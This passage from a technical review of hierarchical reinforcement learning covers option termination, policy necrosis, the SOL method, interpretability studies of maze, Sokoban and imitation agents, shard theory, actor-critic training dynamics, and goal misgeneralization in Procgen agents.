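Liu and Jing compared learned termination with a rule that always ends an option after one step. With a reward of −1 per step, increasing the number of options from one to eight reduced the expected number of steps from 962 to 117 for agents with learned termination, and from 963 to 122 for agents using the one-step rule. The two kinds of agent didn't differ reliably at any number of options, so the benefit of more options didn't come from letting them run longer.

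Their theory offers an explanation. Suppose an agent stops an option unless continuing looks strictly better than choosing again. If the termination rule and the selector use the same estimates, continuing can never look better than choosing the best available option, so the agent stops at every step and behaves exactly as if it had no learned termination rule.

Learned termination can do harm when the selector is designed to explore but the termination rule uses only the current value estimates. Suppose option G gives a reward of 1 three times in four and 0 otherwise, while option B always gives 0.5. One time in 16, the agent's first two tries with G both give 0, so it estimates G's value as 0. The selector adds a bonus for little-tried options, so it would eventually choose G again. But the termination rule leaves out the bonus and keeps B running because 0.5 is more than 0. The agent never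 tries G again to correct its estimate, and it receives on average 0.25 less reward per step than G would give.

This agent's expected loss, averaged over lucky and unlucky starts, grows in proportion to time, but it would grow only logarithmically if the agent chose again at every step. This doesn't contradict the interruption theorem, which assumes true values and a fixed selector. Liu and Jing also give an example where blocking exploration helps, because the current option is already the best. Their selector uses exploration bonuses, whereas option-critic's occasionally picks at random, so the theory only approximates the agents in their experiments.

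The experiments with the original reward, 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, nevertheless followed the expected pattern. With two options, learned termination reduced the number of steps by 12–24% across the five versions of the grid. With four, it changed the number by at most 5% in either direction. With eight, it increased the number by 11–37%. A larger set of options requires more exploration, so the termination rule can interfere with it more often.

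Those figures come from the last 100 training episodes, when the agents were still exploring, so they reflect both what the agents had learned and how randomly they acted. Tests with neural networks were also inconclusive. With eight options, learned termination reduced the number of steps by 29% in one task and increased it by 16% in another, with wide uncertainty in both.

### Policy necrosis

Liu and Jing traced the benefit of extra options to a fault in how each option learns its actions. An option's internal policy stores a preference for each action and converts these to probabilities with the same softmax rule that APC-RL's selector applies to value estimates. Each exponent is an action's preference divided by the temperature, which was 0.001 in the original FourRooms agents. The learning rate was 0.25, so each advantage was multiplied by 0.25/0.001 = 250 before it affected the exponents.

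Suppose an option starts with four equally likely actions, and one of them has an advantage of 0.008. After a single update, that action's exponent is 250 × 0.008 = 2 higher than the others', and its probability rises from 25% to 71%. With an advantage of 0.032, the exponent would be 8 higher and the probability would rise to about 99.9%. These advantages are small compared with the reward of 1 at the goal, so a small error in an early value estimate can almost completely decide which action the option takes.

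The option then has little chance to recover. Repeating the preferred action changes its probability very little, because the softmax update shrinks as that probability approaches 1. Trying a different action could correct the mistake, but the option tries one only about once in 1,000 visits. Liu and Jing call this *policy necrosis*. An option is necrotic in a state if it has settled on an action that no optimal policy would take there.

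They tested this explanation by restoring exploration. After 500 episodes, they copied each agent and trained the two copies for another 500. One copy continued as before, while the other took a random action one time in ten. They then tested both without random actions inside the options. The table gives the expected number of steps to the goal, averaged over the five versions of the grid.

| Options | No added exploration | Exploration restored |
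|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 |

Restoring exploration improved the one-option agent with all 350 random seeds. It then did about as well as an agent with eight options whose exploration had not been restored. This is strong evidence that lack of exploration caused most of its poor performance, because the copies of the one-option agent being compared were identical until exploration resumed in one of them.

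Once the options could explore, adding more no longer helped. With a reward of −1 per step, agents that explored throughout training needed 36.5 steps with one option and 85.0 with eight. Liu and Jing suggest this is because the agent had to divide a fixed amount of experience among more options and the selector had more of them to tell apart.

Agents using neural networks had a similar problem in two versions of FourRooms with continuous movement. With one option and no added exploration, they took 977 and 970 steps on average, close to the limit of 1,000. Adding random actions reduced the averages to 299 and 250, and a training bonus for spreading probability across actions reduced them to 207 and 156. One of these tasks used a temperature of 0.5, so the failure isn't limited to extremely low temperatures.

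These results cast doubt on one of the original comparisons. Bacon and colleagues' actor-critic agent without options used the same temperature of 0.001, so it may have done worse than option-critic because it had only one policy, which could get stuck. This concern applies less to the Atari agents that Harb and colleagues trained, because they received a bonus for varied actions.

### Bad options and bad choices

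An agent can fail in a state because all its options are bad there, or because its selector picks a bad option when a good one is available. Liu and Jing counted these cases separately, using the reward of −1 per step and agents that did not explore within their options. They called an option good in a cell if its preferred move shortened the walking distance to the goal.

As the number of options rose from one to eight, the share of cells with no good option fell from 59.0% to 3.9%. But the share of cells where the selector picked a bad option despite having a good one rose from 0% to 42.7%.

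| Options | No good option (%) | Good option available, bad one chosen (%) | Good option chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0 | 0 | 41.0 |
| 2 | 36.5 | 17.6 | 45.9 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 32.9 | 51.6 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 42.7 | 53.4 |

On average, each option was bad in about 59% of cells, whether the agent had one option or eight. Having more options only made it less likely that all of them would be bad in the same cell. The selector took limited advantage of this, and the share of cells where it picked a good option rose by only 12 percentage points.

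Choosing moves at random would leave almost the same share of cells with no good option. Two of the four moves shorten the path in 65 of the 103 cells, and only one does in the other 38. If each option were assigned one fixed, random move per cell, the chance that no option's move shortened the path would average 59.2% across the cells with one option, 36.5% with two, 15.6% with four and 3.9% with eight. Training seems to have given these options almost no useful information about which way to go.

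This calculation also suggests that the options could fail together because some cells are harder than others. If every cell had the average failure rate, eight independent options would all fail in only about 1.5% of cells. The observed rate is 3.9%, which Liu and Jing attribute to training the options together. But eight random options all fail 10% of the time in cells where only one move is right, compared with 0.4% where two moves are right. This difference is enough to produce the observed rate even if the options are independent.

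The trained selector chose a good option in 53% of cells, while random choice among the eight options would do so in about 41%. The selector had therefore learned something, but it still gave a bad option the highest value estimate in many cells where a good one was available.

Some of these choices may not be estimation errors. Liu and Jing judge an option by whether its next move lies on a shortest path, but its true value depends on what the agent does afterwards. If the shortest path leads to a cell where the agent gets stuck, a detour may be worth more. Researchers would need to compare the selector's estimates with the options' true values to tell which choices are estimation errors.

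Another limitation of the experiment is that the selector still made random choices during testing. This may favour agents with several options, because an occasional switch can break a loop and a one-option agent has nothing to switch to. The step counts for this version are also puzzling. According to the preprint, half of all moves sent the agent to a random free cell. Those jumps alone should land it on the goal after about 208 steps on average, yet the step count given for one option is 959.5. The preprint's description of the jumps may be incomplete.

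Most of the evidence comes from one small floor plan, where researchers can work out the correct moves. In a larger environment, they would need another way to judge the options. A version of the test with the original reward showed a similar pattern: the share of cells with no good option fell from 47.5% to 3.3%, while bad choices rose to 39.2%. This makes the finding more convincing, but it doesn't show how common such errors are in larger agents.

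### Options with their own rewards

Option-critic gives its options no separate objectives, as Klissarov and colleagues note in their survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, SOL, that instead gives each option its own reward and trains the selector on the reward for the whole task. In the dungeon game NetHack, one option earns reward for increasing the score and another for recovering health, while the selector earns reward only for the score.

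Each option's value estimate assumes that the option will stay in control, as in the example of the agent stuck between two goals. SOL's selector avoids this problem because it learns from the task reward which option to run and for how many steps, up to 128, rather than comparing or adding the options' own value estimates.

SOL processes about 43,000 steps per second on one graphics processor, compared with 75 for a public version of option-critic and 50,000 for a similar agent without options. Henaff and colleagues could therefore train it on 30 billion steps of NetHack in about two weeks. SOL scored significantly higher than three other agents: one without options, one without options but trained on a mixture of the task and option rewards, and one with options but trained only on the task reward. These three performed similarly, so neither the hierarchy nor the extra rewards were enough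 on their own to raise the score.

A small treasure game shows why switching matters. The agent has 40 steps. It can go right to collect pieces of gold worth 1 point each, or left to stairs that give 20 points and end the episode. The best plan is to collect eight pieces of gold in 16 steps and use the other 24 to reach the stairs, for 28 points. SOL came close, while the other agents scored 20 or 23. Its selector usually ran the gold option for exactly 16 steps. In a maze where the agent first had to move away from the goal, SOL succeeded about 70% of the time, while the other agents never succeeded.

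SOL's options didn't shrink to single steps. SOL has no termination update that pushes towards stopping, and running an option once for 16 steps gives the selector about the same reward as running it twice for eight steps each. Training also includes a bonus for varied choices, which discourages the selector from always picking the shortest length. The options get a similar bonus for varied actions, so SOL also has some protection against policy necrosis.

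In NetHack, the selector chose the health option more often when the agent was badly hurt. At the lowest experience level, it chose that option 96% of the time, which kept the agent in safer parts of the dungeon until it grew stronger. These choices look sensible, but nobody can calculate the best option in every NetHack state, so there is no error rate to compare with the one for FourRooms.

Henaff and colleagues also tested how extra options affected the selector in the treasure game and a zombie-fighting game. Adding eight duplicate options made no significant difference. Adding two options with irrelevant rewards slowed learning, but the agents eventually did as well as they had without them.

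Most of SOL's success depended on rewards the researchers had chosen with the task in mind. To reduce this dependence, they kept the task reward for one option and rewarded the others according to how easily a trained classifier could identify them from the state. This encouraged the options to visit different places. These agents learned more slowly in the two small games but reached similar final scores. Henaff and colleagues haven't reported the same test in NetHack, and they say finding good option rewards for a wide range of environments remains an open problem.

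## Do networks without a built-in hierarchy contain competing sub-policies?

Henaff and colleagues could see which of SOL's options was running because they had built the options themselves. An agent with implicit selection has no labelled options, so researchers have to look inside its network for any sub-policies. They have done this with an agent that solves mazes, an agent that plays a puzzle game, and networks that imitate other agents. In all three cases, they found internal signals they could change to redirect the behaviour. It is less clear that these signals belong to competing sub-policies.

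### What would count as evidence

Suppose the delivery robot is a single network that goes to the locker when it rains and to the customer's door when it is dry. The network might contain two sub-policies, with rain strengthening one and weakening the other. Or it might contain a single driving routine and a calculation that uses the weather to set the destination. The second design has no competing sub-policies, but it could produce exactly the same trips as the first.

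Disabling parts of the network could distinguish them. If the robot has two sub-policies, disabling the one for the door should make it go to the locker even on dry days. Disabling a shared driving routine would stop it from reaching either place.

Good evidence that a network contains competing sub-policies would be separable internal parts that each favour a different behaviour. The strength of each part should depend on the situation, and comparing the strengths should predict what the agent does. Behaviour that changes with the situation isn't enough on its own.

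### Cheese or corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with PPO to find cheese in a maze. The agent is a network with 3.5 million weights. It receives a picture of the maze and outputs a probability for each of four moves and for standing still. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

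These mazes have no loops, so the routes to the cheese and to the corner usually follow the same path until they split at one square, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They sampled 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside its old region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these 5,239 mazes.

They then tried to predict the agent's choice from three distances:

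- from the cheese to the top-right corner, in a straight line;
- from the decision square to the cheese, in steps;
- from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line.

The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger. On mazes held back for testing, the predictions were right 82.4% of the time, with about 38% fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because the agent chooses its moves at random according to its own probabilities.

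The effect of the second straight-line distance is surprising, because an agent that compared discounted rewards correctly would ignore this distance once it knew the number of steps. Cheese behind a wall can be two squares away in a straight line but thirty steps away on foot, and only the steps delay the reward. Mini and colleagues suggest that the sight of nearby cheese activates cheese-seeking. However, leaving this distance out lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%, partly because it is strongly correlated with the number of steps. They also checked 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes. This distance had the expected effect in nine of them, while the other two distances did in all 13.

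### Redirecting the agent with one number

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way to its output. About halfway through, the maze network has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these grids and found 11 channels with high values at the position of the cheese, wherever they put the cheese.

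To test whether the agent uses these channels, researchers ran it in one maze while replacing the values in the 11 channels with values recorded in another. When the second maze had its cheese in a different place, the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. If the channels carried only the cheese's position, the second figure would have been zero.

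A broader check gave weaker support. Replacing these channels' values with those from a maze with randomly placed cheese changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% across every free square in 30 mazes. Using values from a maze with cheese in the same place changed them by 0.88%, so the position of the cheese accounts for only part of what these channels do. For 11 other channels picked at random, the changes averaged 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively.

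Mini and colleagues then changed a single activation. In one of the 11 channels, they set the grid cell corresponding to a chosen maze square to +5.5. The agent often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

### What the edits failed to do

The edit didn't work everywhere, and it was harder to send the agent to squares farther from the route to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues measured this in mazes without cheese, using the geometric mean of the probability of the correct move at each step of the path. In 13 × 13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These scores are per move, so an agent with a 0.695 chance of the correct move at every step would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 3% of the time.

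Real cheese on the chosen square attracted the agent more strongly than either edit did, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

They also edited the whole layer at once. They recorded its activations with and without the cheese and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They computed a "top-right vector" in the same way, from mazes with and without a path into the far corner. Adding it drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away.

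Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects. This is the study's best evidence for separable parts, since neither edit interfered with the other. But subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, and a cheese vector computed in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Subtracting the vector therefore seems mostly to hide the cheese at one location rather than weaken a sub-policy that seeks it.

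The 11 channels raise the same problem. They record where the cheese is, much as the second delivery robot records its destination. They might serve a sub-policy for reaching cheese, or a shared routine that moves the agent to whatever place they mark. Mini and colleagues identified internal parts only for cheese-seeking, so they couldn't compare its strength with that of corner-seeking and check whether the agent follows the stronger one.

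### Shard theory

Before supervising the maze study, Alexander Turner started a research programme called shard theory with Quintin Pope. They propose that training gives an agent many *shards*, which are influences on its decisions. Past rewards shape these influences, and particular situations activate them. For example, a baby who has enjoyed sweet juice might develop a juice shard, which affects what the baby does when a juice bottle is in view. Several shards can be active at once, and each "bids" for certain plans, making the agent more likely to choose them. Reward strengthens the ways of bidding that led to it.

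The theory also claims that most shards concern things the agent represents in the world, such as juice, so the agent as a whole is poorly described as maximising reward. It holds that which shards form depends heavily on the agent's early experience, and that some shards may steer the agent away from situations that activate competing shards. The competing shards then receive less reinforcement and lose influence.

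A shard is a looser idea than a sub-policy. It may be a simple reflex, and it doesn't need its own reward or value estimate. Chang and colleagues built an auction into their agent and could read every bid, whereas shard theorists use bidding to describe what happens inside an ordinary network. According to *Shard Theory*, an overview of the hypothesis, researchers can already test some of its predictions in reinforcement learning agents, and the theory could be rejected for failing to explain some facts about human behaviour.

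One objection is that "a shard bid for it" fits any behaviour equally well, so it doesn't predict what the agent will do. If the agent goes to the cheese, an observer can say the cheese shard bid higher, and if it goes to the corner, that the corner shard did.

*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* is an attempt to make the idea testable by giving the bids numbers. Its example is an agent with one shard for eating doughnuts and another for staying thin:

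| Situation | Doughnut shard's bid | Thinness shard's bid |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Nothing remarkable | 1 | 1 |

The framework does not specify how a shard's bids combine when several situations hold at once. Suppose there is a doughnut in the room, another next door, and a mirror. If the bids add, the combined bids are 16 for the doughnut shard and 12 for the thinness shard; if they multiply, they are 50 and 10. An agent that chose in proportion to the combined bids would follow the doughnut shard 57% of the time under the first rule and 83% under the second, so its behaviour could show which rule fits better.

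One discussion of the framework applies the same idea to the maze agent. A researcher would propose a cheese shard and a corner shard, with bids that depend on something like the distance to the cheese. The proposal fails if no consistent rule from situations to bids predicts the agent's moves. It also fails if the rule doesn't compress the observations, for example if it just lists every situation and the agent's move in it.

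By this standard, the maze agent gives shard theory some support, because a formula with three distances and four fitted numbers predicted 82% of its choices. But under the softmax rule, only the difference between the bids matters, so bids of 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as a single calculation that scores "go to the cheese" at +2. The formula therefore can't show that the network computes two bids. To show that, researchers would have to change one bid without changing the other, and the edits to the maze network only partly did this.

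Another reply to the objection, from the same discussion, is that shards are supposed to be reasonably far-sighted, so not every behaviour could come from one. That would make the theory easier to test, but it conflicts with descriptions of shards that include simple reflexes.

### Reading plans from a Sokoban player

The maze study doesn't show whether the network represents a whole route or only a place to head for. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports representations of whole routes in an agent that plays Sokoban. The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. It can't pull them, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable.

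The agent has three layers of memory, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and it updates them three times before each move. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure.

Bush and colleagues used probes, small classifiers trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The correct answers depend on what the agent does later in the game. The simplest probes used only the network's 32 activations for one square, yet they did far better than similar probes that received the visible puzzle instead.

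If researchers draw the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. This let Bush and colleagues watch the agent build and revise a plan. The agent extends routes forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at a time. In one puzzle, it first marks an obvious route that turns out to be impossible, then replaces it with a longer one. In another, it changes the target for one of the boxes.

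Extra computation improves these plans. The researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 puzzles, which gave it 15 extra memory updates. Over those updates, the decoded plans became better predictions of what the agent later did.

They also tested versions of the agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training. When given five steps to wait, the versions with more readable plans tended to improve more, measured by additional puzzles solved. But plan readability and the benefit from waiting could both simply grow with training, so the interventions are stronger evidence that the agent uses its plans.

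Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. In some, the agent had to walk to the boxes, and in others it had to push a box to a target. There were 200 levels of each kind, including rotations and reflections. The agent normally takes the short route. To make it take the long one, the researchers changed its memory using the directions that their probes had learned to associate with each answer. They added the direction for "never" at squares on the short route, and the direction for the required move at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with how often it did so after random changes of similar size.

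| Layer changed | Walking, probe-based change (%) | Walking, random change (%) | Pushing, probe-based change (%) | Pushing, random change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The effects of the random changes varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so just disturbing the memory can sometimes push the agent off the short route. The probe-based changes worked much more often in every row. In the illustrated examples, the researchers marked only the start of the long route, and the agent's decoded plan then followed the rest of it.

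### Competing plans or one revised plan?

These experiments show that plans in the agent's memory guide its behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that plans compete. When the agent extends several routes at once, the routes usually belong to different boxes, so they are parts of one solution. The clearest alternatives, such as an impossible route and its longer replacement, appear one after the other.

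The interventions come closer to testing for competition, because the agent could follow either route and switched when the researchers suppressed one. But the researchers also marked the start of the other route, so the results don't show that the long route was already active as a weaker competitor.

Such a rival plan could exist without appearing in the pictures, which show only the most likely answer for each square. Researchers could look for one by tracking the second most likely answer during the extra memory updates. If two plans were competing, the agent should be easier to switch from one to the other when the gap between their strengths is smaller. Until someone shows this, the simpler explanation is that the agent is refining a single plan.

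The agent also may not need to compare values to revise its plans. It could revise them in the same way by extending routes through free squares and erasing any that reach a dead end, without estimating each route's return. Bush and colleagues interpret the revisions as evidence that the agent evaluates plans by their consequences, and checking whether a route is possible would count as evaluation in that sense.

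They also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network and in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether all kinds of agents can learn to plan in all environments.

### A controller for a network that imitates

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for behaviours that last many steps and that a second network could call up. They studied autoregressive networks, which predict the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones, as language models do. They trained these networks on recordings of expert agents visiting coloured squares in a particular order. The networks learned to predict each next action and, as a secondary task, the next observation. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for where the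 expert was heading.

One environment was a 7 × 7 grid with eight colours. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant had to walk between four colours, and the network controlled its eight joints directly.

The test tasks were longer than the recorded ones. In the grid, the agent had to visit 12 colours in order instead of six. The colours came in fixed pairs, each of which counted as one subgoal, and none of the five changes from one pair to the next had occurred in the recordings. The ant had to visit four colours instead of three, and its sequence also included changes that weren't in the recordings. A wrong colour ended the episode, and the agent received a reward of 1 only for completing the whole sequence. Choosing actions directly from the pretrained network's predictions succeeded about once in a million attempts.

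Kobayashi and colleagues froze this network and trained a second one, the metacontroller, to change the activations in its middle layers. The change depends on a short code z, which the metacontroller updates at every step:

zₜ = βₜ × (new candidate code) + (1 − βₜ) × zₜ₋₁

When β is near 0, the old code stays, and when β is near 1, a new one replaces it. β therefore works much like an option's termination rule. The metacontroller learned by improving the frozen network's predictions of recorded actions, with a penalty on how much information its codes could carry. During this stage, it had access to each full recording, including future steps.

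The metacontroller was not given the boundaries between subgoals. Even so, β settled close to 0 or 1 and jumped to 1 almost exactly when the expert changed subgoals.

The researchers then trained a new policy to choose the codes, using the reward for the whole task. This policy had access only to past information, and each code stayed active until β crossed a threshold. They call the method internal reinforcement learning. In the terminology of options, the new policy is a selector, and the frozen network helps carry out the selected behaviour.

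Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both environments. The researchers compared it with four alternatives, none of which learned the tasks within a million episodes:

- ordinary reinforcement learning on the pretrained network's individual actions, using GRPO, a method common for language models;
- CompILE, an earlier method that also learns sub-policies from unlabelled recordings;
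- a metacontroller that had to choose a new code at every step;
- a metacontroller trained together with the network it controlled.

The version that chose a new code at every step started with a fairly high success rate but did not improve. Keeping the same code across steps therefore seems to help the policy learn from its successes as well as find them. The researchers built the tasks from subgoals, which suits this method unusually well, and they warn that its large advantage may not carry over to other settings. The ant's scores are also relative to an expert that completed the test task only 70% of the time.

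### Were the sub-policies there already?

The metacontroller might have found sub-policies that the network already contained, or it might have created them. There is some evidence that the network already contained them. Before the metacontroller existed, linear probes on the grid network could read the expert's current subgoal with an accuracy that rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% halfway through the network, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four subgoals. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, because the expert's first few moves may not reveal where it is going. But the probe results don't settle the question, because a network could represent the expert's subgoal without having a sub-policy that it could run on demand.

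Kobayashi and colleagues tested this by training a simple controller for each subgoal, using labels for the correct subgoal at every step. When they switched these controllers on in the right order, the frozen network completed the new, longer tasks at a high rate. Each controller had thousands of adjustable weights, so it could have supplied some of the skill. However, controllers generally worked better on the new tasks when the base network had been pretrained for longer, which suggests that the base network supplied some of the skill too.

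When the metacontroller and the base network trained together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the start of a sequence and never again. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that pretraining had given the frozen network an internal structure that matched the subgoals. In the grid, though, the jointly trained network started from random weights, so it lacked both pretraining and freezing, and the comparison can't separate their effects. In the ant experiment, the jointly trained network started from the pretrained weights and still failed, which shows the benefit of freezing but not what pretraining contributed.

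The metacontroller's codes also gave only partial control. The researchers collected codes that had been active when the ant reached a particular colour. In new layouts, switching to such a code at the 30th step raised the ant's success at reaching that colour from 23% to 36%. For a change of colour that never occurred in the recordings, the rate rose from 10% to 24%. The codes can therefore carry over to new situations, but the ant still failed in most attempts. The researchers note that random sampling had produced the codes, which may have made them less precise.

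Most likely, the pretrained network already had much of the skill needed to walk to each colour, and the metacontroller learned to activate it and to decide when to switch. The skills didn't depend on estimates of reward, because the recordings contained none. Any probabilities the pretrained network gives to heading for blue or for red reflect what experts did in similar situations. Reward began to influence the choice only when Kobayashi and colleagues trained the new policy to select the codes.

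## Does the value estimate decide what a trained policy does?

Reward can shape an agent's choice even if the agent doesn't estimate reward when it chooses. Editing a value estimate can change what a Q-learning agent does next, but a trained actor normally runs without its critic. The actor's choices depend on how differences in value moved it towards one strategy during training, and on whether the critic's errors moved it towards the wrong one.

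### How training shifts weight between strategies

Suppose an actor chooses between strategies A and B, and one adjustable number θ sets the probability p that it picks A. With two choices, the softmax rule becomes

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

If the strategies have true values Q(A) and Q(B), the expected return is pQ(A) + (1 − p)Q(B). A small increase in θ raises p at the rate p(1 − p), so it changes the expected return at the rate p(1 − p)[Q(A) − Q(B)]. Policy-gradient training moves θ by this amount times a step size α. The change in θ then passes through the softmax rule, which multiplies it by p(1 − p) again:

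change in p ≈ α[p(1 − p)]²[Q(A) − Q(B)]

The better strategy always gains, but how fast it gains depends heavily on how often the actor already uses it. The squared term is 0.0625 when p is 50% and about 0.0001 when p is 1%, so the better strategy gains about 640 times more slowly at 1% than at 50%.

For the delivery robot at a discount of 0.9, the locker (A) is worth 0.62 more than the door (B). With a step size of 0.1, an actor that starts by choosing the locker 10% of the time needs about 210 updates to choose it half the time. Starting from 1%, it needs about 1,700 updates, and from 0.1%, about 16,300.

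Much of this delay arises because the agent learns only from what it does. If a teacher supplied labelled examples of A instead, every example would move θ towards A, however rarely the actor chose it. Learning at 1% would then be only about 13 times slower than at even odds.

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked out what happens when one network has to learn different choices for different situations. In their smallest example, there are two situations, each with its own correct action, which earns a reward of 1. The policy has one parameter for each situation and one that both share. If J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities of choosing correctly in each situation, J₁ changes at a rate proportional to

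2[J₁(1 − J₁)]² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

The first term is the earlier squared term, doubled because two parameters now affect each choice. The second term is interference through the shared parameter, since moving it towards one correct action moves it away from the other.

Suppose the robot should use the locker in rain and the door in dry weather, and initially chooses correctly 30% of the time in rain and 5% in dry weather. The formula gives rates of +0.078 for rain and −0.005 for dry weather. The robot's dry-weather choices get worse while it learns what to do in rain, and when they start to improve, it has even less relevant experience to learn from. Its overall performance stays almost flat for a long time.

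In simulations that started with poor performance, 20% of runs went through a very flat plateau of this kind. The plateaus disappeared when Schaul and colleagues either gave each situation its own network or trained on randomly chosen actions. With eight situations, the agent tended to learn the later ones one at a time, and each plateau lasted much longer than the one before. Schaul and colleagues suggest that the actions could stand for whole options, but caution that many deep reinforcement learning agents show no such plateaus, perhaps because common training techniques prevent them.

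With three or more strategies, training can even favour a worse one over the best at first. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example in which the policy starts with a 1% probability of choosing the best action, 5% for the second best and 94% for the worst. Training first draws the policy towards the second-best action. If the starting probabilities of the best and second-best actions are swapped, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates.

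*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a survey, reports that if the gradients are exact and the steps small enough, this kind of training eventually reaches the best policy, but can take exponentially long. In practice, training stops well before then. A finished policy may therefore prefer a strategy because that strategy had an early lead, even if every value used in training was correct.

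### When an error in the critic biases the actor

Some critic errors have no effect on the average direction of learning. Suppose the actor learns from the full return and uses the critic only to supply a baseline b, which it subtracts from the return. After choosing A, the policy-gradient rule moves θ by (1 − p)[Q(A) − b], and after choosing B, by −p[Q(B) − b]. (Both amounts are before multiplying by the step size.) Weighting each by how often it happens gives

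p(1 − p)[Q(A) − b] − (1 − p)p[Q(B) − b] = p(1 − p)[Q(A) − Q(B)]

The baseline cancels, provided it is the same whichever strategy the actor chose. The table shows this for the delivery robot at even odds.

| Baseline | Change in θ after A | Change in θ after B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.09 (correct) | +0.155 | +0.155 | +0.155 |
| 0 | +2.70 | −2.39 | +0.155 |
| 8.09 (3 too high) | −1.345 | +1.655 | +0.155 |

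With the correct baseline, either trip makes the robot more likely to choose the locker, but with a baseline of zero, each trip strongly reinforces whatever the robot just did. At a step size of 1, a single trip to the door would cut the probability of choosing the locker from 50% to 8%, and the robot would then rarely try it again. So noise alone can leave an actor stuck with the worse strategy, much as in policy necrosis, even though the average update favours the better one.

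An error in the critic can change the direction of the average update to θ when the critic's estimate of the *next* state enters the target. The robot's remaining value is 6.00 after one step towards the locker and 5.31 after one step towards the door. If the critic overestimates the value after the door step by 1, the one-step targets are 0.9 × 6.00 = 5.40 for the locker and 0.9 × 6.31 = 5.68 for the door. The average change in θ is then −0.07 instead of +0.155, so with more data the policy would learn the wrong choice more reliably.

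With generalised advantage estimation at λ = 0.95, the same isolated error adds only 0.045 to the door's apparent value, and the locker's remains higher. If the critic overestimates every remaining state on the door route by 1, the errors together add 0.21. An overestimate of about 3 along the whole route would reverse the choice.

Long-lasting errors matter more when the discount is close to 1. At a discount of 0.999 and the same λ, an error shared by the next 50 states changes the first step's advantage by about 91% of the error's size. The agents in the best-known experiments on learned goals, described below, used these settings.

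The critic can also affect the actor through shared weights. Many agents process the observation with one shared network, which then feeds separate outputs for actions and values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if the critic's training dominates, the shared part may become good at predicting value but poor for choosing actions.

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) illustrate the conflict with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The right action depends only on whether the current part is defective, but the value also depends on how many parts are left. They tested actor-critic agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. When PPO used separate networks, the critic's internal features carried 35% more information about which training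 level the agent was in than a shared network's did, and the actor's carried 20% less. PPO also performed better with separate networks than with a shared network that had four times as many parameters.

The critic still influenced the actor after the two were separated. When Garcin and colleagues gave a separate critic an extra training objective that arranged its features by value, the actor's observations often contained more information about value. The actor hadn't become better at extracting this information, so the critic had probably changed where the agent went. The change usually hurt performance. Garcin and colleagues attribute the influence to the critic's role as a baseline, but their agents also used generalised advantage estimation, so some or all of it may come from the bootstrapped part of the target.

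### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked what an actor has learned when two goals earn the same reward in training. They trained PPO agents on modified Procgen games and then tested them on levels where the two goals came apart:

- In CoinRun, the agent crosses a level full of obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the far right in training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.
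- In the first maze, the cheese was always in the upper right corner in training. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the agent still went to the corner.
- In the second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way.
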